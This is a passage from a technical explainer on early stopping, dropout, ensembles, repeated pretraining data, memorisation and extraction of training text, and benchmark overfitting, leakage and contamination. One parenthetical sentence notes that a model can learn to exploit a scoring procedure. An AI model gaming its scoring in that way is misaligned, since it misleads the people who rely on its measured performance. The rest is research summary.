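### Early stopping, dropout, augmentation and ensembles

Early stopping regularises without changing the loss function. The user saves a copy of the model after each epoch, stops training once validation loss has not improved for a set number of epochs, and keeps the copy with the lowest validation loss. In the three-point example, gradient descent from zero with η = 0.05 gives a slope of 1.5 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ) after t steps. After five steps the slope is 1.01, almost the same as with a ridge penalty of λ = 1. Stopping as soon as validation loss stops improving can be a mistake,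 because Song and Ye's larger networks generalised long after they had memorised their training problems.

Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability p at every training step and divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p, so that the average stays the same. The finished model uses all its units. For a linear model with dropout on its inputs, the expected squared error on one example is

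(y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The second term is a ridge penalty that weighs more heavily on variables with large values. In deep networks the correspondence is only approximate.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs, with their labels unchanged. Training then minimises the average loss over the alterations as well as over the examples. The method depends on somebody knowing which alterations leave the answer alone: a mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored "b" is a "d". (Adversarial training, a relative of augmentation, uses alterations designed to cause errors.)

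An ensemble averages the predictions of M models, trained for example from different random starting points. If each prediction has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

ρv + (1 − ρ)v / M

If the predictions of five models have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, their average has 44% of the variance of a single model. Averaging doesn't change the bias or reduce the part of the variance that the models share. Training and running M models takes M times the computation of one.

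The most direct way to reduce overfitting is to train on more data from the same source. Doubling the number of readings, for example, halves the average variance σ²p/n of a least-squares fit. For years, so much data was available for language models that other remedies hardly mattered.

### Language models and repeated text

When a model trains on each passage only once, its training loss on a passage is measured before it has learned from that passage. Training loss and validation loss are therefore nearly the same, and overfitting is slight. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, describe how regularisation and ensembling lost importance when such single-pass training was common and are now regaining it. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, pretraining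 compute grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3%, so developers increasingly have to repeat data.

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, up to about four passes over the same text give almost the same loss as an equal amount of new text. After that the returns diminish sharply. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, restate the formula from that work, in which U unique tokens and R repetitions are worth

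U × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

new tokens, where R\* is a fitted constant. If R\* were 15, three repetitions would be worth 2.7 passes over new text, and sixty would be worth only 14.7.

In the formula fitted by Muennighoff's group, repeating training data can stop helping but can never do harm. Kim and colleagues showed that repetition can do harm. A model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, got worse after too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. They also note that Muennighoff's group had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

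Lovelace and colleagues therefore added an explicit cost of overfitting. In its simplest version, the validation loss of a model with N parameters is

E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here E is the unpredictability of the text itself, the next two terms fall as the model and the amount of training grow, and the last is the loss added by repetition. Each repetition adds more loss when the model is larger or the dataset is smaller. In the best-fitting version, each repetition also adds more loss than the one before.

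Researchers tested formulas for choosing a model's size and number of training epochs by training the models that each formula gave. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better). With 500 million unique tokens, a formula that treats repeated text as new gave a 390-million-parameter model trained for 8 epochs, which had a perplexity of 18.95. With twice the computation, the same formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and perplexity rose to 20.44. With that doubled computation, the formula that includes a penalty for overfitting gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and perplexity was 17.73.

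This is the opposite of Muennighoff's advice to prefer smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to a part of the 2023 formula that came from another group's training runs. When they refitted that part to Muennighoff's own runs, the disagreement disappeared. Their explanation is convincing, but the best number of epochs still depends on how strongly developers regularise the model.

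### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Language models are usually trained with a weight decay of 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 cuts the penalty for repetition, P, by about 70%. It also raises the loss when models train on the data only once, so the usual value was reasonable while text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues used values up to 3.2 for their largest models, and loss then fell steadily as the models grew. Baron and colleagues' experiments imply that the best weight decay rises by about a third when the model doubles in size, rises by almost 60% when the number of epochs doubles, and falls by about 45% when the amount of unique text doubles.

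Ensembles lowered the loss more than tuning weight decay and enlarging a single model. For training on 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe could reach a loss of 3.75 at best. Tuned weight decay and ever larger single models would lower it towards 3.43, and ensembles of ever more 300-million-parameter models would lower it towards 3.27. Combining the two approaches would lower it towards 3.17, which the standard recipe could match only with about five times as much text. All these figures except the first are limits of fitted curves that no real model reaches, but an actual ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a loss below 3.43.

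The best members of a large ensemble had trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each member was more overfitted. This fits the variance formula, because averaging removes much of the variance that overfitting adds. To avoid running many models at once, the researchers had an ensemble of eight generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best small model trained normally.

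Weight decay is not always the most important setting. With batches of 64 sequences and a billion tokens, Min found that the best weight decay stayed at 0.3 throughout. Shuffling the documents into new sequences every epoch and applying weight decay to the parameters that represent individual tokens also helped. Combined with sharing those parameters between the model's input and output, these changes moved the largest model's best stopping point from 20 epochs to 32. More unique text also delayed overfitting. Min's results differ from Kim's partly because Min's largest model had about five times as much text per parameter. All these experiments used at most a few billion unique tokens, so their exact values may not apply to commercial models trained on trillions.

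### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, in a different pattern on every pass. A passage of L tokens has 2ᴸ such patterns but only L prefixes for predicting the next token, so random masking acts as data augmentation when text is repeated.

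In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion and autoregressive language models on the same limited data. A diffusion model trained on half a billion unique tokens did about as well on benchmarks as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion models also overfitted in runs of up to 1,000 epochs. Overfitting began later with more unique data and earlier in larger models. Diffusion models also needed more than 100 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach their best performance.

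Researchers disagree about how much of the advantage comes from diffusion itself. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. With that setting and 100 million tokens, their 257-million-parameter diffusion model also had the lower validation loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the other model's was 3.42. They call the two comparable because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the true loss.

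Much of the reported gap seems to have come from underregularised autoregressive models, although this comparison used losses at modest sizes, and Ni's main results concern benchmark scores. Random masking also seems to have a separate benefit. When Xu and colleagues trained strongly regularised autoregressive models on masked copies of the text as well as the original, the further improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

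### When validation loss and task performance disagree

Ni and colleagues found that an autoregressive model's validation loss can start to rise long before its benchmark scores fall. They trained a billion-parameter model on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs and tracked the loss on the right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Once the model began to overfit, both losses rose, but the loss on the wrong answers rose faster.

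A model can overfit by one measure while still improving by another. Suppose the loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question rises from 2.0 to 2.6, and the loss on the wrong answer rises from 2.2 to 3.1. Validation loss gets worse, but the gap in favor of the right answer grows from 0.2 to 0.5. Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about some stretches of text, which raises the loss sharply but may not lower a multiple-choice score at all.

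Stopping training at the lowest validation loss may be too early if the goal is to answer questions correctly. It is safer to track the measure that matters in use, on separate held-out tasks. But a rising loss is still a problem when the model's probabilities need to be reliable, and with enough repetition of the training data, benchmark scores fall as well. Validation loss can also help in comparing models. In Kim's experiments, the models and ensembles with lower validation loss also made fewer errors on average across three benchmarks.

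### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning recreates the classical conditions for overfitting, with a very flexible model and perhaps a few thousand examples. Practitioners usually train for few epochs with small step sizes and early stopping, or train only a small set of added parameters and leave the rest fixed. Ordinary weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, and so away from what the model has already learned. Replacing its penalty with λ Σ(wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)² instead pulls each parameter towards wⱼ⁰, its value before fine-tuning.

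That may be why weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 30.6% with the reference settings to 34.5%, and repeating the data as well raised it to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the single model still used the reference settings. Most fine-tuning datasets are also far smaller than 4 billion tokens, and extra epochs are riskier with only a few thousand examples.

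## Memorisation of training data

Training repeatedly on the same text also makes a language model more likely to store passages of it word for word. This is memorisation, which means keeping information about particular training examples beyond the general patterns they share. Memorisation is different from overfitting, though people often equate the two. Overfitting means worse predictions on new data, whereas a model that can recite a poem may predict all other text as well as it did before it memorised the poem. Under some conditions, a model has to memorise to predict as well as possible.

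### Why storing single examples can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measured memorisation by leaving an example out. For a training set S, the memorisation of example i is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S gets i right] − Pr[a model trained on S without i gets i right]

The probabilities allow for randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. If networks always label a penguin photograph correctly after training on it, but only 20% of the time otherwise, the photograph's score is 0.8. The first term, averaged over all the examples, is the training accuracy, and the second is the accuracy on unseen examples. Average memorisation therefore equals the generalisation gap in expectation. Both were about 0.14 for Zhang's Inception network trained on true labels. We cannot conclude from this equality whether a network that memorised less would have predicted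 better.

Feldman argues that a model that did not memorise training labels would often be less accurate on new data. Photographs of birds, for example, vary in species, pose and background, and he treats each combination as a separate subpopulation. He assumes that a model cannot label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen a member of it. If the distribution is long-tailed, rare subpopulations together make up a large share of cases, and many of them appear exactly once in a sample of n examples. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n and will probably turn up again, while others are so rare that they hardly affect accuracy. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two kinds. Storing a label from the second kind does almost no harm, but ignoring one from the first causes errors later, so the best policy is to store them all.

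The cost of not storing them can be calculated. A subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average frequency of the subpopulations seen once is

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Each such example that a model gets wrong adds about τ to its error. Feldman considers 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a sample of 50,000 examples. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. About 17% of new cases come from subpopulations missing from the sample. With ten equally common labels, even the best method can only guess on those cases, which gives it an error of about 15%. A method that also guesses on the examples seen once adds about 7 percentage points (0.9 × 17% × 0.47).

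The argument also covers mislabelled examples, provided the given label is still the most likely one. If many similar examples contradict a label, memorising it is unnecessary and can be harmful. The argument's most questionable assumption is that a model can't work out the label of a rare case from common ones. The better a model can do this, the less it gains from memorising.

### Removing the memorised images

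Measuring these scores directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They also used the same networks to estimate how much each training image affected the accuracy on each test image.

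In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen images. The images with the highest scores were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, as the theory predicts.

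In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, of which 774 were each paired with only one training image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the removed images had helped very little with test images other than their close matches.

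Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the photographs. The strongest pairs, fewer than a fifth of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same series, which would be less common in real use. The benefit also depends on how varied the data is. The same search found only 35 pairs among handwritten digits, which vary little. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts language studies as support for the theory, but finds it unclear how well the settings in some of the proofs match typical datasets.

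If the theory is right, preventing memorisation should reduce accuracy. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that guarantee that no single example changes the model much, does seem to do so. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which differential privacy lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%. The loss should be worst for under-represented groups, because the model has few other examples of them to learn from.

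### When memorising does harm

When many labels are wrong, memorisation makes predictions worse, as it did for the nearest-neighbour classifier. A method cannot simply keep the useful rare examples and discard the mislabelled ones, because the two are statistically indistinguishable during training, as *SoK* (2023) notes in its review of the subject.

Memorising correct answers can also harm a language model's performance. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, added questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank sentences, to the training data of language models. The models became less accurate on WinoGrande questions they had not seen. Their accuracy was particularly low on sentences that differed only slightly from a memorised one, probably because they repeated the memorised answer even when a changed word made a different answer correct.

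### Four definitions

Retraining a large language model without each example is impractical, so researchers also use other definitions of memorisation, and these can give different results for the same model.

| Definition | A model has memorised an example if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | it predicts the example better than models trained without it | Requires many training runs |
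| Extraction | it reproduces the example in its output | Misses stored text that never comes out, and may count text that is easy to guess |
| Membership inference | its behaviour reveals that the example was in the training data | Does not show how much the model stored |
| Compression | it allows a shorter encoding of the example than general knowledge would | Requires a good measure of general knowledge |

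The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The model picks the most probable token at each step, so one early deviation can prevent a match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that Meta's Llama 1 13B fails to reproduce in this test. When the model instead samples each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, it produces the exact passage about one time in seven. For OLMo 2 32B, another language model, allowing small deviations from the training text raised the share of tested Wikipedia passages that count as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

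The simplest membership test classifies a passage as training data if the model's loss on it is below some cutoff. Evaluating such a test fairly requires training and non-training passages that are otherwise similar. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles written before and after a model's training date, but later work found that clues to the date were enough to separate the two groups.

### How much a language model can store

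Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used the compression definition to measure storage in bits. An ideal code spends log₂(1/p) bits on a text to which a model gives probability p. The researchers encode each training text once with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language, and once with whichever of the reference model and the trained model gives it the higher probability. The saving is the unintended memorisation:

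memorised bits = log₂(1/p_ref) − log₂(1/max(p_ref, p_trained))

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. What it has learned about language in general counts as generalisation. Without that distinction, a model that could do arithmetic would seem to have memorised every sum it got right.

To rule out generalisation, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Across models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters,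 the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

With real text, unintended memorisation rose with dataset size until the models were full, then fell. Test loss was highest when the information in the dataset roughly matched the model's capacity, which is another instance of double descent. One explanation is that a model without room to store each example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

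Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure extrapolated from models with at most 20 million parameters, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If this capacity were shared equally across the training data, a 50-token passage would get a tenth of a bit. Reproducing the passage would require about 150 bits if ordinary prose carries 3 bits per token even for a good model, so memorisation looks negligible at first sight.

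But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally among its training texts. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 300,000 bits, or 0.001% of the capacity. If it stored nothing else, the model could in principle store about 96,000 such novels, which would make up less than 0.1% of its training data. The average is therefore compatible with a model recalling a few texts almost completely and most others not at all.

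### Whole books

Large models can reproduce some texts almost completely. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues extracted all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reproduces part of the output. On the estimates above, the book would occupy about a millionth of the model's capacity. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of commercial systems in August and September 2025. Plain requests yielded 76.8% of the same book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, but most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, yielded 10% or less.

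A famous book probably appears many times in training data, in copies and quotations. Studies of finished models cannot easily show whether this repetition causes memorisation, because a text may also be easy to memorise for other reasons.

### Repetition and timing

Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to separate these causes. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts into some of the training runs, and chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. The models with insertions did as well on general benchmarks as those without, so they memorised without any visible overfitting.

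The table gives the results of a loss-based membership test on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen inserted text as more like training data than a randomly chosen text the researchers left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
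| Passages from little-known books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How well a model memorises a text depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training set. With the same insertions, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all measures than models trained on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Morris and colleagues found that it became harder to infer whether a text was in the training set as the dataset grew relative to the model. Their fitted formula implies that the loss test should do no better than chance on an average example from a modern language model's training data. Hubble suggests that texts with many copies are exceptions to this average and are easy to identify.

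Timing also had a large effect. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, 1-billion-parameter models had not memorised them by the end. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the models memorised more than when the same texts were spread throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive material early and diluting it with more data. Both precautions are sensible, but the largest Hubble run used only a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens in Morris's example, so it remains unknown how many copies are safe in a commercial model.

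### Removing duplicates

A more direct precaution is to remove repeated text before training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2022. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages less often. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that retraining models without duplicate sequences greatly reduced the privacy risk.

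In the Hubble results, the membership score for book passages falls from 0.996 with 64 copies to 0.54 with one. Morris and colleagues removed every repeated 64-token sequence from their web text. With enough training data, their models then completed training passages hardly more often than passages outside the training data, so the remaining successes came from text that was easy to predict.

Deduplication keeps one copy of each rare example, so by Feldman's argument it should reduce accuracy less than methods that limit the influence of every example. It is less effective against text that recurs in altered form. Gan and colleagues cite evidence that models can memorise text by combining partly overlapping passages. When Wei and colleagues replaced repeated biographies with paraphrases, the models still revealed personal details. Given only a person's name, the larger model revealed these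 details more accurately after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies, at least when there were many paraphrases.

### What counts as proof

Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text does not prove that a model memorised it, because suitable prompts can make a model output almost anything. Cooper thinks that a long enough match is overwhelming evidence, and gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper's position seems right for ordinary prose that is absent from the prompt. If the passage averages 3 bits per token, a model that had never seen it would produce those 50 tokens with probability about 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁵. A long match is much weaker evidence when the text is predictable, such as one word repeated a thousand times.

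Cooper wrote in response to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper reporting that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. The paper's measure counts every run of at least five words that a model's output shares with the book. Five words carry about 20 bits, so the odds of a given run matching by chance are roughly one in a million. However, the researchers generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains and compared each output with the whole book, which made some coincidental matches inevitable. The prompts also included summaries of the passages, which a model could have used to rebuild short phrases. In 24 of the 243 results, measured memorisation was 20–51% of the book, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

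Cooper says the work lacks a negative control, which would apply the same procedure to books published after the models were trained. Cooper considers it very plausible that these models have memorised much more than researchers have found, but questions whether this measure shows it.

Failing to extract a passage from a model is only weak evidence that the model did not memorise it. In one of the Hubble models, Wikipedia passages inserted four times had a measurably lower loss than passages left out, but a test based on exact reproduction detected no difference until passages were inserted 16 times.

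## How tests come to overstate what a model has learned

A language model that has memorised benchmark questions can repeat their answers without being able to answer new questions of the same kind. Researchers call the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in training data contamination. It is one form of data leakage, in which training draws on information from the test set, or on information that would be unavailable in real use. Scores can mislead without any leakage, too. Researchers who try many models on one test set may pick a model that happens to suit its examples, and some of the test's own answers may be wrong. (A model can also learn to exploit a scoring procedure, but that is a fault in what training rewards.)

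Overuse of a test set and errors in its labels need different remedies. A new test set from the same source corrects for overuse of the old one, but it will contain just as many wrong answers if the same process produces its labels.

### The best of many models

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher tests them on the same 1,000 examples. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above 90%, or a little over 92%, although that model is no better than the others. With 10,000 test examples, the highest score would average about 90.7%.

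For k models and n test examples, this excess grows roughly in proportion to √(ln k / n), so even 10,000 models would raise it only from about 2.5 standard errors to 3.9. But this calculation assumes that the researcher fixed all the models before seeing any scores, and in practice people look at the scores before designing the next model. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, the guarantee for such adaptive use is exponentially worse in k and no longer gives a useful bound once k reaches n.

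In a contrived example, a researcher guesses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no test questions by tossing coins, submits 1,000 such sets of answers, and learns only the score of each. The best set will get about 55% right. The researcher then reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question. The sets now average only about 51.3% correct, but their small advantages add up. The vote gets about 79% right on the test, though it would get 50% on new questions.

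Overfitting through repeated use of a test set is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen in ordinary analysis. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used held-out data to check which variables were correlated with the label, built a classifier from those variables, and measured its accuracy on the same held-out data. The measured accuracy was higher than the classifier's accuracy on new data. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used both to choose the variables and to test the classifier. The paper proposes a procedure called Thresholdout, which reports the result from the training data unless it clearly differs from the result on the held-out data, and adds noise to what it reveals about the held-out data.

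### Two rebuilt tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two most heavily used tests in image recognition. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and the same instructions for labellers.

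| Accuracy in % | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: an early convolutional network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best network on the original test | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

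Every model did worse on the new images, but the rankings hardly changed. If researchers had overfitted heavily to the original tests, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had more earlier scores to learn from. Instead, each percentage point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

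A uniformly harder test would produce much the same pattern, so these results don't show that better models are also more robust. In a simplified version of a model that Recht and colleagues offer, accuracy is Φ(s − d), where s is a network's skill, d is the difficulty of the test, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising d by 0.45 reproduces the new accuracies of all three CIFAR-10 models in the table to within about 0.2 points. On that reading, the new test set back older and newer models equally. This is good evidence against overfitting that grew year by year, but test reuse could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, as the researchers acknowledge.

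They thought harder images were the more likely cause. For ImageNet, they had shown each candidate image to at least ten paid annotators and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it showed a given category. They built three test sets from the same pool. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, which was chosen to match the original test. It fell by 3.2 points on a set with an average of 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on the set of most frequently selected images, which had an average of 0.93.

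Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how the new images were matched to the original ImageNet images. Ten annotators give only a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. The original images had already passed a filter for being easy to recognise, whereas the new candidates came more or less straight from the photo site Flickr. If nine out of ten annotators select one image of each kind, the estimate for the Flickr image is more likely to be too high. Matching images on these estimates therefore makes the new test harder than the old one. When the team showed each image to 40 new annotators, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new images matched to them.

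After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. Adaptive overfitting might explain some of this, as might other small differences between the two sets of images. A decade of intense reuse therefore seems to have inflated ImageNet scores by a few points at most.

### Competitions on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It divides each test set, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Since both parts normally come from the same distribution, a large gap between the two scores suggests adaptive overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle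 as clear evidence that reusing test data causes significant overfitting.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of overfitting. The highest-scoring submissions showed some evidence of it, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the competitions that were exceptions had very small test sets or did not split their data randomly. In one, the test data were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. They also point out that competitors with nearly equal scores can change places in the final ranking through noise alone, which may have contributed to Kaggle's reputation for overfitting.

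There are several plausible reasons why reuse does so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that one is the similarity between models. If the random errors in the 100 scores above have a correlation of 0.75, the luckiest model's expected advantage falls by half, to a little over one point. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that another is the number of possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but rules out only one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Researchers also tend to ignore models that fail to beat the previous best, so they extract less information from the test than they could.

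Automated tuning on validation data can end with a setting that predicts worse on new data than one it had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that this happened in about 40% of runs. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reduced the problem considerably compared with a single validation set.

Despite these results, a small benchmark can still overstate a model's accuracy. HumanEval, a widely used programming test for language models, has only 164 problems. If 100 models each had a true accuracy of 90% and made errors independently, the best of them would score above 95% on it.

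### Eight kinds of leakage

Leakage is more damaging in practice. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) reviews errors in scientific papers that use a model's accuracy as evidence, and sorts the leaks into eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers report accuracy on the training examples |
| Preprocessing before the split | They duplicate rare cases first, so copies land on both sides |
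| Variable selection before the split | They choose the most predictive variables using all the data |
| Duplicates | The same record occurs in the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate variables | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Temporal leakage | A model of future events trains on data from after the test period |
| Dependence between training and test cases | A model meant for new patients trains and is scored on images of the same patients |
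| Biased choice of test cases | An autism study leaves out the borderline cases |

Selecting variables before setting aside a test set is an easy mistake to make, and it can make useless variables look predictive. Suppose a study has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that have no connection with the illness. The measurement that best matches the diagnoses will agree with about 69 of them by luck. If the researchers choose that measurement using all 100 patients and then set aside 20 as a test set, it will be right for about 69% of those 20, but for only about half of new patients.

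The last type in the table, sampling bias, is leakage only in a broad sense. No information passes from the test cases into training, so a more natural name is a mismatch between the test distribution and the population of interest. Kapoor and Narayanan note that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also makes a model look better than it is.

Their review found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. An updated list from May 2024, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, has 648 papers in 30 fields. The researchers treated the original count as a lower bound, because different fields use different names for the same errors and most of the underlying reviews examined only the papers, not their code. The totals don't measure what share of all such research is faulty or how much each error mattered.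 The share of affected papers varied widely between reviews, from 156 of 171 in one on law to 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging.

In political science, several papers had claimed that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage in every paper that made this claim. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, they had used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

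### Detecting contamination

Developers train language models on so much web text that it is likely to include any public benchmark. The most direct way to check whether this has inflated a model's score is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote over 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on properties such as how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Without the matching, a lower score might only mean that the new questions were harder, as with ImageNet.

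Two audits from 2026 avoid the work of writing new questions, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code-writing models on 19 benchmarks. They reworded the instructions or renamed variables in the code, in five steps of increasing strength, and recorded the largest fall in performance between consecutive steps. The idea is that a memorised answer depends on the exact wording, so performance should collapse when the wording changes.

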